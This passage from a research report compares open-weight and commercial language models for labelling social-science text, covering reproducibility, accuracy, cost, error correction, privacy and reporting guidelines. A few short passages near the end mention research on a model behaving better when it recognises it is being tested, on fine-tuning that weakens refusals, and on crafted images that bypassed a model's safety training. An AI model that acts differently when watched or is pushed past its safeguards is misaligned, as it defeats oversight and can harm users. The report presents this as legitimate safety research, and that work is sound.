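A study that reports only overall shares can often tolerate a 4% change in individual labels, provided the changes roughly cancel out.

### How to freeze a local set-up

A team that wants exact repeatability has to keep constant everything that can change an answer. Cankaya found that the number format has the largest effect, followed by the routine that computes attention and then the type of GPU. Batch size and how the model is split between GPUs matter less.

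| Item | What to save | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The files, and a hash of each | A developer replacing files under the same name; a damaged download |
| Quantization | The number format, and the routine that processes it | A smaller version that answers differently; routines with random results |
| Chat template | The template with a fixed date, and the exact tokens of a few complete prompts | Hidden start tokens, changing dates, added instructions |
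| Software | A container with all the programs, and the driver version | Updates that change defaults or the order of additions |
| Hardware | The type and number of GPUs, and how they share the model | Differences between chips and between ways of dividing the work |
| Batching | The batch size or batch-invariant mode, the number of simultaneous requests, and the caching settings | Other requests affecting the rounding |
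| Seed | The seed of every request | Different random draws; accidental copies of the same draw |
| Other settings | Temperature, top-p, repetition penalty and length limit, even where they are defaults | Programs with different defaults |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different code. A container is a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs.

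The team should test the set-up before the main study. It can label a few hundred posts one at a time, restart the server, and label them again in a different order with many requests at once. If the hashes of the two output files match, the set-up is probably stable. If they don't, the team can turn on batch-invariant mode or go back to single requests, and repeat the test. Running the same posts on a rented GPU of the same type shows whether the saved files are complete.

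Even in batch-invariant mode, a server setting can change a model's answers. Servers read long prompts in pieces, and Suzuki reduced the size of these pieces with the mode on. The text of 122 of 776 answers changed when the server processed eight items at once, but nothing changed when it processed one at a time.

Other tools in the study need the same treatment. Suzuki's system used a separate model to read scanned pages. Without batch invariance in that model, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 scanned documents. A team that saves a hash of each stage's output can see where a difference began.

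Few published studies preserve this much. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 papers from major machine learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025 that used locally run open-weight models. Only 43% linked to a GitHub repository that listed the required software, and such lists don't always give exact versions.

### When the hardware is gone

The European Union requires medical device records to be kept for at least ten years, or 15 for implants. Suzuki notes that a GPU model may not remain available that long. A container built in 2026 may therefore not start on the hardware available in 2036. Software also goes out of date. By January 2026, 43 of the 121 self-hosted programs that Pape and colleagues surveyed had gone six months without an update.

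Saved raw outputs are an exact record of what the model answered. With the weights, later researchers can also rerun the study on new hardware, though some answers will probably differ. They should first run the original posts and list every label that changes. If 4% of the labels change and the main result stays the same, they can label new posts or try a different prompt. After a provider shuts down a closed model, researchers can no longer use it to rerun the study, label new posts or test other prompts.

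Exact results may also be reproducible without the original GPU. Cankaya, who works on ways to verify international agreements about AI, wrote a program that imitates the arithmetic of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. It predicted, bit for bit, the results of a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, the calculation behind one step of an answer. Emulating millions of tokens this way would probably be too slow, but the program could help settle a dispute about a few answers.

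### Licences and shared servers

A team can include the weights in its archive only if the licence allows redistribution. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow this. Others attach conditions or limit use to non-commercial research, and a model that the team fine-tuned usually inherits the terms of the original. If the licence forbids sharing, the team can keep a private copy and publish the hashes, so that anyone who gets the files from the developer can confirm that they match. But if the developer removes the model from the internet, only people who already have a copy can rerun the study.

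Research groups without suitable hardware can rent a GPU by the hour and run their own container on it. They then control the weights, the software and the batches, as they would on a machine in the laboratory. But the data leave the building, so renting may not be suitable for interviews or medical records.

A university or public computing centre can instead run a few open-weight models for many research groups. This spreads the cost and keeps sensitive data within an institution the researchers already have agreements with. But the server is still shared, so other groups' requests affect the batches, and the staff will want to update the software. For repeatable research, the centre would have to offer batch-invariant mode, keep each model and its software unchanged until an announced date, and publish the hashes and settings. It could also let researchers download the container, so they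 can continue elsewhere when the centre replaces its GPUs.

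## How do local and commercial models compare in accuracy and cost?

Models that fit on a laptop now come close to commercial services in accuracy on many text-labelling tasks. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, compared five local models with four API models on 34 labelling tasks from political science. Comparing the best model from each group on each task, Hilbig found that the API model led by 0.015 in F1 score on average, and that the local model matched or beat it on nine tasks.

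### Thirty-four tasks on a laptop

The tasks ranged from deciding whether a tweet by a member of Congress was uncivil to sorting British voters' answers into 50 issues. Every model labelled the same texts, usually 500 per task. The local models ran on one MacBook with 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Access | Mean F1 (34 tasks) | Mean accuracy (33 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | API | 0.668 | 77.7% |
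| GPT-5.5 | API | 0.660 | 77.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Local | 0.648 | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | API | 0.647 | 77.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Local | 0.639 | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | API | 0.632 | 74.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Local | 0.629 | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | Local | 0.608 | 74.9% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Local | 0.593 | 74.4% |

The F1 scores look low partly because, in tasks with several categories, Hilbig averaged them across the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On the voters' answers, GPT-5.5 chose the right issue 94.6% of the time but had an F1 score of 0.547.

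Hilbig compares models run on a laptop with models run on company servers. This is slightly different from comparing open models with closed ones, because the server group includes DeepSeek's models, which Stoltz and colleagues list as open-weight.

The gap between local and commercial models depends on the task. Hilbig classed tasks as simple if they had a short prompt and fewer than three labels actually used, and as complex if they had at least eight labels actually used or needed several yes-or-no answers per text. On simple tasks, the best API model averaged 0.740 and the best local model 0.735. On complex tasks, the averages were 0.605 and 0.555. Both groups did worse on complex tasks, but the local models' scores fell more. In *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, Lin and Zhang (2025) had found a similar decline in GPT-4 when it extracted facts about protests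 from newspaper articles, where it did well on whether police were present and poorly on questions with many categories.

The 0.015 gap is between winners that Hilbig picked after seeing the scores, which nobody can do before labelling. A researcher who used one model for everything would score 0.020 lower with Gemma 4 31B than with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The local group also had one more chance of a lucky score, because its winner was picked from five models and the API winner from four. But the settings helped some of the API models, because OpenAI's models reasoned before answering while the local models had reasoning switched off.

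Hilbig ran each text through each model once, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much the labels vary between runs. Many of the labelled texts were public, so any of the models may have been trained on them, and nobody can tell whether this helped the local or the API models more.

No model performed best in every case, so Hilbig advises researchers to label 100 to 300 of their own texts by hand and test several models on them. Lin and Zhang recommend using at least 100 to 200 texts to improve the prompt and a separate set of the same size to measure accuracy, because a prompt tuned on one sample will score higher on that sample than on new text.

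Samples of this size are large enough to identify a bad model but too small to rank two good ones. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of 200 labelled texts, the difference in their accuracy is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. A team that finds two models this close can reasonably choose between them on price, privacy or repeatability.

### Run times, prices and failed answers

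On the MacBook, a typical task of 500 texts took about 5 minutes with Qwen3 30B-A3B, 7 minutes with Gemma 4 26B and 29 minutes with Gemma 4 31B. Labelling all 16,425 texts in the benchmark cost about $4 with GPT-5.4 nano and $71 with GPT-5.5. OpenAI also has a discounted queue for requests that can wait, and 7,605 GPT-5.5 requests sent through it cost $14.13.

At the same rates, two million texts would cost roughly the following.

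| Model | API charge | Time on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | $490 | |
| GPT-5.5, discounted queue | $3,700 | |
| GPT-5.5, immediate answers | $8,600 | |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | None | 14 days |
| Gemma 4 26B | None | 19 days |
| Gemma 4 31B | None | 81 days |

Short comments with a short prompt would cost less to process than Hilbig's mix, which includes news stories and long codebooks. A server with a good GPU would finish much sooner than a laptop.

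Researchers can save time by putting several texts into one prompt, so that the model processes the instructions only once. With ten texts per prompt, the local models ran 1.23 to 1.86 times as fast, and their average F1 scores changed by no more than 0.025. But some combinations of model and task failed badly. Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72% of a set of Mexican requests for government information, for example by returning the wrong format or a label that wasn't on the list. Qwen3 30B-A3B failed on 51% of the texts in a task on types of protest, and in a separate test GPT-5.5 failed on 68% of them. With one text per prompt, only 95 of 147,825 answers were unusable.

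These failures are easy to detect, and a program can resend the texts one at a time. Researchers still need to count the failures, because the texts that fail may differ from the others, as refused posts do.

### Small models trained on the task

Researchers can also train a much smaller model on their own labelled examples, which for several years was the most accurate choice. *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models with DistilBERT, a small classifier trained on hand-labelled tweets from American news organisations. Each model had to identify political tweets and tweets containing an "exemplar", a person mentioned to illustrate a story. GPT-4 matched DistilBERT on political tweets, but none of the other models came close to DistilBERT on exemplars. With one prompt, GPT-4 found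 only about 10% of them.

The exemplar result shows that training helps a classifier apply a technical term. Most readers share a meaning of "political", but a classifier can learn from a thousand examples how the coders applied "exemplar". Carammia, Iacus and Porro (2024) reached a similar conclusion with larger models in *Rethinking Scale*, where fine-tuned open Llama models matched or beat GPT-4 on tasks with 15 to 46 categories.

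Prompted models have improved a great deal since then, and trained classifiers no longer outperform them as reliably. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted models matched or outperformed trained ones at judging sentiment, but trained models were still better at identifying genre and topic. Newer models don't always do better. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave the best results on sociability but did comparatively poorly on competence.

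A prompted model can now replace a large amount of training data in classifying terrorist attacks. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, trained a general model with 149 million parameters on 170,623 incidents and used it to identify the type of attack in later ones. It was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 79.3% for ConfliBERT, whose developers had first trained it on writing about conflict. In a version of this task in Hilbig's benchmark, GPT-5.4 nano got 75.0% of the labels right using only written instructions. The figures are only roughly comparable because, unlike in Hilbig's benchmark, Meher's models could assign several types to one attack.

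Meher's two models did about equally well on bombings and kidnappings. Most of the difference between them came from hijackings and other types that make up less than 2% of incidents. A team that studies hijackings therefore needs to check accuracy on those incidents, whatever the overall score.

A trained classifier can also learn to rely on obvious keywords. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) labeled Reddit posts as being about anxiety if they came from the anxiety forum. The best commercial model had an F1 score of 0.846, and a trained classifier with 110 million parameters had 0.831. But 69.3% of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. Deleting such words lowered the score of a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters by 25.4 points, and that of a commercial model working from instructions alone by 8.6. The fine-tuned model would therefore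 do much worse than its original score in a study of people who haven't yet named their condition.

### How far behind are the best open-weight models?

The largest open-weight models are a few months behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

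Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. This may be because open models' training data contain more of the public questions, which would make their developers' progress look faster than it is. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they haven't released.

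For simple labelling, the lag hardly matters. Gemma 4 31B, a far smaller model than Kimi or Ergo, came within 0.02 of the best API model in Hilbig's benchmark. The lag matters more for long codebooks and for projects in which a model works alone for hours, such as collecting and cleaning a dataset. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that both open and closed models can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but only closed models can do tasks of eight to twelve hours, and open models catch up about four months later. Models succeed only about half the time on tasks at the limit of their range.

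The lag also matters in safety research on the most capable AI systems, because a test of an open-weight model may miss a dangerous ability that closed models already have.

The best open-weight models don't run on a laptop. The size of a model's weights in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 4 bits per parameter, Gemma 4 31B needs about 16 gigabytes. Amazon Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, needs about 550 gigabytes, so most research groups would have to use a computing centre or a hosting service.

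### What labelling errors do to a finding

A few points of accuracy can matter more or less than they seem to, depending on which texts the model gets wrong. Two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of hateful posts that it labels hateful, and specificity is the share of other posts that it labels harmless. If the true share of hateful posts in a group is $p$, the measured share is

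$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)$$

When both rates are the same in two groups, subtracting one group's measured share from the other's gives

$$\text{measured difference} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true difference}$$

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and the true shares of hateful posts on two forums are 30% and 20%. The measured shares are 32.5% and 25%. Both forums look more hateful than they are, and the measured gap between them is 7.5 points instead of 10. A study of this kind will correctly show which forum has the larger share, but it may miss small differences.

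Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can show a gap where none exists. Suppose 20% of posts are hateful on both forums, but people on the second forum often write in a dialect that the model mistakes for abuse.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A | 0.85 | 0.90 | 20% | 25% |
| Forum B, more false alarms | 0.85 | 0.80 | 20% | 33% |
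| Forum B, more missed hate | 0.75 | 0.90 | 20% | 23% |

The false alarms create a gap of 8 points, while an equal loss of sensitivity creates a gap of only 2, because there are four times as many harmless posts as hateful ones. The false alarms could even reverse a real difference. If 25% of Forum A's posts were hateful, its measured share would be 28.75%, still below Forum B's measured share of 33%.

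The choice of model can change a result even when the models are equally accurate overall. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that leading models often disagree about individual texts, so each adds its own pattern of errors to the statistics. An estimate is unbiased only if those errors are unrelated to the variables in the study.

### How the choice of model and prompt can reverse a conclusion

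Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label the texts in 37 social science tasks, using five to seven prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test on the models' labels and again on human labels, which they treated as correct.

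GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The open-weight Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same error rates. Baumann and colleagues' overall measure of wrong conclusions, which gives equal weight to cases with and without a true difference, was 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest.

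Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

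The 94% is less surprising given how many combinations were tested. Each hypothesis had at least 90, and 90 unrelated tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The combinations also included very small models that a careful researcher wouldn't use. With only the seven best models, the figure was 70%. The 31% includes results that are barely significant with human labels and barely insignificant with a model's labels. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of published findings are wrong.

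But Baumann and colleagues also found errors for strong effects, and high accuracy didn't rule them out. In one task with an F1 score of 0.96, 16% of the conclusions were wrong. Agreement between human coders didn't predict which tasks would avoid these errors either.

Running a model locally does not prevent LLM hacking, and may make it easier, since there is no fee for trying another 50 prompts. But it also lets critics rerun all the alternatives later. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register the model and prompt before they start, and report every combination they tried.

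### Correcting an estimate with a hand-labelled sample

If the error rates are known and the same everywhere, a researcher can work backwards from the measured share:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With the rates above, a measured share of 25% gives a corrected share of (0.25 + 0.90 − 1)/0.75, or 20%. The formula fails if the researcher takes the error rates from another study or a different forum.

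A safer method is to label a random sample of the study's own posts and measure the model's bias on them. Let $\hat{y}$ be the model's label and $y$ the human one, with 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless. The corrected estimate is the model's average over all posts, plus the average difference between human and model in the sample:

$$\hat{p} = \text{mean}_{\text{all}}(\hat{y}) + \text{mean}_{\text{sample}}(y - \hat{y})$$

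Suppose a model labels 25% of 100,000 posts as hateful. In a random sample of 500 of these posts, the model labels 127 as hateful and human coders label 103, which is 4.8 percentage points fewer. Subtracting this difference from 25% gives a corrected estimate of 20.2%. To compare two forums, researchers need a sample from each, since the model's bias may differ between them.

Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning extend this idea to regressions. Fang and colleagues provide notebooks that demonstrate software for both. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that using the model's probability for every label, instead of only its top choice, can affect how precise the corrected estimate is. Researchers can get these probabilities from a local model, but not from some commercial ones.

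The model's labels add more when the model is more accurate. With the human labels alone, the estimate from 500 posts would have a standard error of 1.8 points. Adding labels from a model with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 would lower it to 1.5 points, equivalent to hand-labelling about 740 posts. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97, the estimate would be as precise as one from nearly 2,400 hand-labelled posts. A team can weigh the hand-labelling saved by a more accurate model against the model's price.

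This also helps explain Baumann and colleagues' surprising finding that using 1,000 human labels alone lowered the share of wrong conclusions to about 20%, better on average than any method that included the models' labels. The corrections brought false positives down to around the intended 5%, but they also increased the share of real differences that studies missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and uncorrected model labels. A team with few human labels and a mediocre model can't get a precise answer with any method.

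*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests labelling 5% to 10% of the corpus by hand. This rule works poorly for very small or very large corpora, because precision depends far more on the number of labelled texts than on their share of the corpus. Five percent of 1,000 documents is only 50, while 5% of two million is 100,000, many more than most studies need.

A simple random sample can also contain too few of the errors that matter. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a study in which 13% of job postings belonged to the category of interest and the model missed 55% of them. These misses caused all of the bias in that study, but a random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 of them, spread over ten groups. A team can oversample the texts where it suspects misses, provided it records each text's chance of selection and weights the results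 to match.

Labelling conversations needs extra care because a model's errors can depend on the surrounding messages. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that language models' toxicity labels made it falsely appear that addressing someone as "you" escalates an argument. The labels agreed well with human labels despite this problem, and correcting for measured error rates didn't remove it. The paper recommends hand-labelling a sample that covers each kind of exchange a study compares, and basing the final estimate on those human labels.

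### What leaves the researcher's machine

When a team labels text through an API, the provider receives the text, the instructions and any background in the prompt, such as a speaker's age or home town. Removing names often isn't enough, because an interview about a rare illness or a local scandal can still identify the person. Stoltz and colleagues note that people who use the ordinary ChatGPT website, unlike API customers, have to opt out if they don't want OpenAI to train on what they type. A research assistant who pastes interviews into the website instead of using the project's API account could break a promise to the participants.

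Several kinds of rules can forbid sending data to a provider:

- A consent form may promise that only the research team will see the answers.
- An archive's data-use agreement may ban outside services. Hilbig gives such bans as a reason to use local models.
- European data protection law requires a contract with any company that processes personal data for a university, and further safeguards if the data leave the European Economic Area.
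- American health privacy rules require hospitals to have a similar agreement before a company handles identifiable patient records.

With the right contract, a commercial service can be lawful even for sensitive data. But if the consent form or the archive forbids using one, the team has to use a local model or human coders, however large the difference in accuracy.

Local processing avoids sharing data with an outside company, but the team still has to encrypt the laptop and control who can read the model's logs. A model fine-tuned on confidential interviews may also reproduce passages from them, so the team may be unable to publish the model's weights.

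### Hardware, skills and staff time

In a small study, hand labeling costs more than running a model. Two coders who each label 500 posts at a minute per post need about 17 hours in total, which comes to about $420 at $25 an hour. That is nearly six times the cost of running GPT-5.5 on Hilbig's entire benchmark. Researchers need those hand labels whichever model they use.

Setting up a local model also takes time. Two extra days of a research assistant's work would cost $400 at the same wage, enough to buy about 90,000 labels from GPT-5.5 or 1.6 million from GPT-5.4 nano. A team with 10,000 posts therefore saves no money by using a local model unless it already has the skills and a suitable computer. A local model is more likely to save money when the team labels millions of texts or repeats the work often. Testing ten prompts or running five seeds multiplies an API bill but only adds running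 time on a local machine.

For the largest datasets, neither a laptop nor a leading commercial model is practical. Carammia and colleagues wanted to classify an archive of 10 billion tweets and estimated that commercial models would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At the speed of Gemma 4 26B on Hilbig's MacBook, the job would take about 266 years. Carammia's team chose fine-tuned open models on a computing cluster.

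Researchers disagree about how much skill fine-tuning requires. Lin and Zhang think the need for programming and knowledge of deep learning keeps many social scientists from trying it, while Meher argues that a researcher with a laptop and a free weekend can now build a working classifier. Both can be right, because training a classifier is now quick, but discovering that it relies on the word "anxiety" still takes someone who knows the material and thinks to check.

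## When is a closed model justified, and what should a study report?

Researchers studying how a commercial chatbot treats its users have to test that chatbot, even though its provider may change it next month. Most other studies could use either a closed or an open-weight model, and a growing number of researchers argue that anyone who chooses a closed one should have to explain why.

### The case for open models by default

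In 2023 the political scientist Arthur Spirling called on researchers to use open-weight models. A year later Palmer, Smith and Spirling made the demand more specific in a comment titled *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*. Under such a rule, researchers could still use a closed model if they gave a good reason, and reviewers would judge the reason.

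Barrie, Palmer and Spirling supplied evidence the same year. In Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's account of Barrie and colleagues' argument, a method should ideally be exactly repeatable by other people and give results that don't depend on one particular tool. Another team can repeat ordinary statistical work exactly if it has the same data, code and computing environment. Crowdsourced labelling can't be repeated exactly, because nobody can rehire the same workers, but a different crowd gives about the same averages. A closed language model meets neither requirement. When Barrie and colleagues repeated labelling tasks over several months, language models varied more from run to run than crowd workers did. The exception was a Llama model run on the researchers' own machine, which varied less than the workers.

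Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this but think the comparison favours human workers, because it set several models against a single pool of workers. A fair test, they say, would also use several pools, such as three new research assistants each month. They also propose a looser standard, under which a rerun succeeds if it produces the same distribution of results. A closed model can meet that standard while it is available, but not after its provider retires it. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera build their own methods around open-weight models.

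McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) make the same case for psychology in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*. They want researchers to put open models first and to standardise their reporting. Stoltz and colleagues advise sociologists to start with a small open model and check it on their own task. They give replicability more weight than benchmark scores, partly because published scores are often misleading. They cite a team that re-examined seven papers reporting that a training method had improved models' reasoning. The papers had understated how well the models did before the training, and the team could not find the improvements. A small lead in a published comparison is therefore a weak reason to choose a closed model.

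### The case for closed models

Hundreds of millions of people use commercial chatbots, so an experiment on whether these chatbots change users' opinions would be less informative if it tested a model that hardly anyone uses. Michaelov and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical of closed models, agree that such research should generally test the commercial products.

Some tasks also need the strongest model available. Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone doesn't justify using a closed model, because outsiders can't verify that the comparison was fair. This is a sound objection to relying on a company's published scores, but it is much weaker if a team tests both kinds of model on its own hand-labelled texts and finds that the closed one makes half as many errors. Tests for dangerous abilities can also justify a closed model, because open-weight models lag behind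 closed ones.

Many teams lack the hardware and skills to run a large model. Fang and colleagues favour local models for repeatability and privacy, but still think commercial APIs may be the easiest way for many social scientists to start. Michaelov and colleagues point to companies that host open-weight models cheaply, and to two public facilities, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, where researchers can study models' internal activity for free. A host can change how a model runs without telling anyone, so Michaelov and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that hosted open-weight models solve the problem of changing versions.

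*Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* compares commercial language models to the licensed software that economists already use, and notes that economists who use APIs mostly do so to collect or encode data. The comparison works well for a team that labels texts once and archives the labels, but less well for reruns, because a university can usually keep an old copy of a statistics program running but can't do the same with a retired closed model.

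### Three problems with studying a closed model

Michaelov and colleagues ask which conclusions a closed model can support. Their framework covers research that draws general conclusions about models, such as "this model reasons well about physics", and they describe three problems.

Two studies that name the same model may have tested different systems. GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the undated name could switch from one to another. Some chat products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, which alone may give two researchers different answers to the same question on the same day. A provider could solve the versioning problem by letting researchers choose an exact version and guaranteeing access to it for years, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that does.

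The credit assignment problem is that outsiders can't tell which part of a service produced an answer. In 2023, researchers found that a language model did better at arithmetic when it was connected to a calculator. If a closed service does well on an arithmetic test, a researcher can't tell whether the language model did the sums or passed them to another program. The test still shows how good the product is, but it doesn't support a conclusion about the abilities of language models.

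Information restriction is a problem because many tests need more than a model's text output. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of Marissa, who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something as a substitute. To test a model's grasp of the physical world, a researcher compares the probability it gives to "leaves", which is unusual but would work, with the probability it gives to "water", which wouldn't. If a closed model only returns the completion "clothes", the researcher can't compare the two probabilities.

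The researcher could ask the closed model which of the two makes more sense, but the test would then also measure skill at answering questions. That tends to favour larger models with more training in following instructions, so a comparison could make closed models look better than they are. Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that writes "I am 90% sure" of a diagnosis may have given that diagnosis a quite different probability.

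### Matching the model to the claim

How much these problems matter depends on the aim of the research. Michaelov and colleagues sort common aims as follows.

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generating solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring how a model behaves | Only if the versioning problem is solved | Yes |
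| Comparing models | Only if the versioning and credit assignment problems are solved | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or code |

One documented success is enough to show that a task is possible, and nothing the provider does later changes that. Similarly, whether a mathematical proof is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

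A single study can make several claims that need different evidence. Suppose a team tests whether a popular chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice about dieting. It sends 1,000 questions and gets 12 dangerous answers. The finding that the chatbot gave such advice holds even if the company later changes the product. The 1.2% rate applies to the product as it was that week, so the team should report the dates and save every answer. The team can't conclude that the company trained the model badly, because a hidden instruction or a faulty filter could also explain the answers. Testing an open-weight model would support stronger conclusions about that model's behaviour, but none about the chatbot teenagers use.

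Researchers can't use a closed model for experiments on internal activity, because these require access to the model's weights. For example, to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, a team could record its internal activity during tests and ordinary conversations, look for a pattern that differs between them, then suppress the pattern and see whether the answers change. To study how training produced the pattern, the team would also need a model with published training data and intermediate versions, such as Pythia or OLMo.

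Fine-tuning is less clear-cut, since some providers have offered it as a service. A team could use such a service to show that a few hundred harmful examples weaken a model's refusals. But the team could not choose its own training method or examine which parameters changed, so it would have trouble explaining why the refusals weakened.

The framework needs to be adapted somewhat for studies that use a model only to label text. A political scientist who has a model classify speeches draws conclusions about the speeches, not the model. The framework's checklist exempts papers in which a model proposes solutions and the researchers evaluate them by other means. A labelling study comes close to this exemption if the researchers hand-label a random sample and use it to correct the estimate, because the accuracy of the result then depends on the human labels. A closed model is therefore defensible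 in many labelling studies, as long as the team saves the model's answers.

### What researchers do with the weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed frequently cited papers on eight families of open models to see how people use open weights. They found 258 papers, published between 2019 and 2024, whose research required access to the weights.

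| Use of the weights | Share of papers | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Adapting a model to a task, such as answering chemistry questions |
| Examination | 27% | Analysing parameters and internal activity |
| Compression | 27% | Making a model smaller or less precise so that it runs on cheaper hardware |
| Other modification | 16% | Changing a model to improve its efficiency, abilities or behaviour |
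| Continued pretraining | 8% | Adding general knowledge, such as a new language |
| Combination | 8% | Merging models, or linking text and images |
| Hardware tests | 1% | Measuring how models run on different chips |

Researchers who worked with closed models almost always only sent prompts and studied the answers. None of the papers in the main sample on GPT-4 and Claude 3 fine-tuned a closed model, so Miller and colleagues searched separately and found eight papers that fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.

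The percentages show that a rule favouring closed models for their higher scores would exclude whole lines of research. They don't cover all research with open models, because Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted such models. They also don't show that researchers with open weights produce better work.

Several of those lines of research concern safety. One team found that even small edits to a single layer of a model could make it give unsafe answers about biotechnology and finance. Developers who adapt models need to know about such side effects. Another team used a model's parameters to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. One image made the model reveal information from the conversation, and another bypassed its safety training. Defenders can learn from such attacks, but anyone who downloads the weights can also design new ones.

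### What the reporting guidelines require

Three recent sets of guidelines cover much of the same ground. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) separates what authors must do from what they should do. It was drawn up with a team of 22 researchers and revised until June 2026. Fang and colleagues wrote a practical guide for the social sciences and humanities, and Michaelov and colleagues wrote a checklist of three questions for papers that make general claims about models.

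| | Baltes and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Michaelov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version, settings and date | Required | Recommended, in an automatic log | Enough detail for a reader to use an identical system |
| Prompts | Required, with exceptions for confidential material | Recommended, including earlier drafts | No separate item |
| Open-weight model | Recommended as a comparison | Recommended where repeatability or privacy matters most | Expected, unless the authors justify a closed one |
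| Human labels | Recommended where no suitable benchmark exists | Essential, and kept separate from the texts used to write the prompt | No separate item |
| Repeated runs | Recommended, with a reason for the number | Suggested as a way to get more stable labels | No separate item |

All three consider a model's name too little information. They differ most over what should happen when a paper falls short. Baltes and colleagues tell reviewers that a missing version number or setting usually calls for a minor revision. Michaelov and colleagues consider it valid to reject a paper that uses a closed model without justifying its conclusions. Both positions make sense, because authors can easily add a missing detail but can't fix a conclusion that their model could never support by revising the paper.

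The guidelines also approach accuracy differently. Baltes and colleagues cite fixed thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. A value of at least 0.8 counts as reliable, and one between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. Fang and colleagues want each team to set its own target in advance, based on what the analysis needs. The two approaches are compatible, since a team can use the thresholds to judge its human coders and set a separate target for the model. Baltes and colleagues also warn that if several models replace human coders, the models may agree because they share the same bias.

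Behavioural scientists have their own checklist, GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel, Barrie, Spirling, McLoughlin and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026 as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Researchers fill it in separately for each model they used for a different purpose, and submit it with the paper. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also recommends that authors say which of their findings most need testing on other models or later versions.

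There is little evidence yet on whether people follow these guidelines. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) includes the GUIDE-LLM form, but one example doesn't show how common this is. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 72 security and software engineering papers from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one methodological problem specific to language models, and the authors discussed only 15.7% of the problems. A second review, of 572 collections of programming tests, found that 64% reported a single run without controlling for randomness. Most of this work predates the guidelines, so it shows why researchers wanted them but can't show whether they help. Authors may also have a reason to report less, because some evidence suggests that disclosing AI use reduces readers' trust in them.

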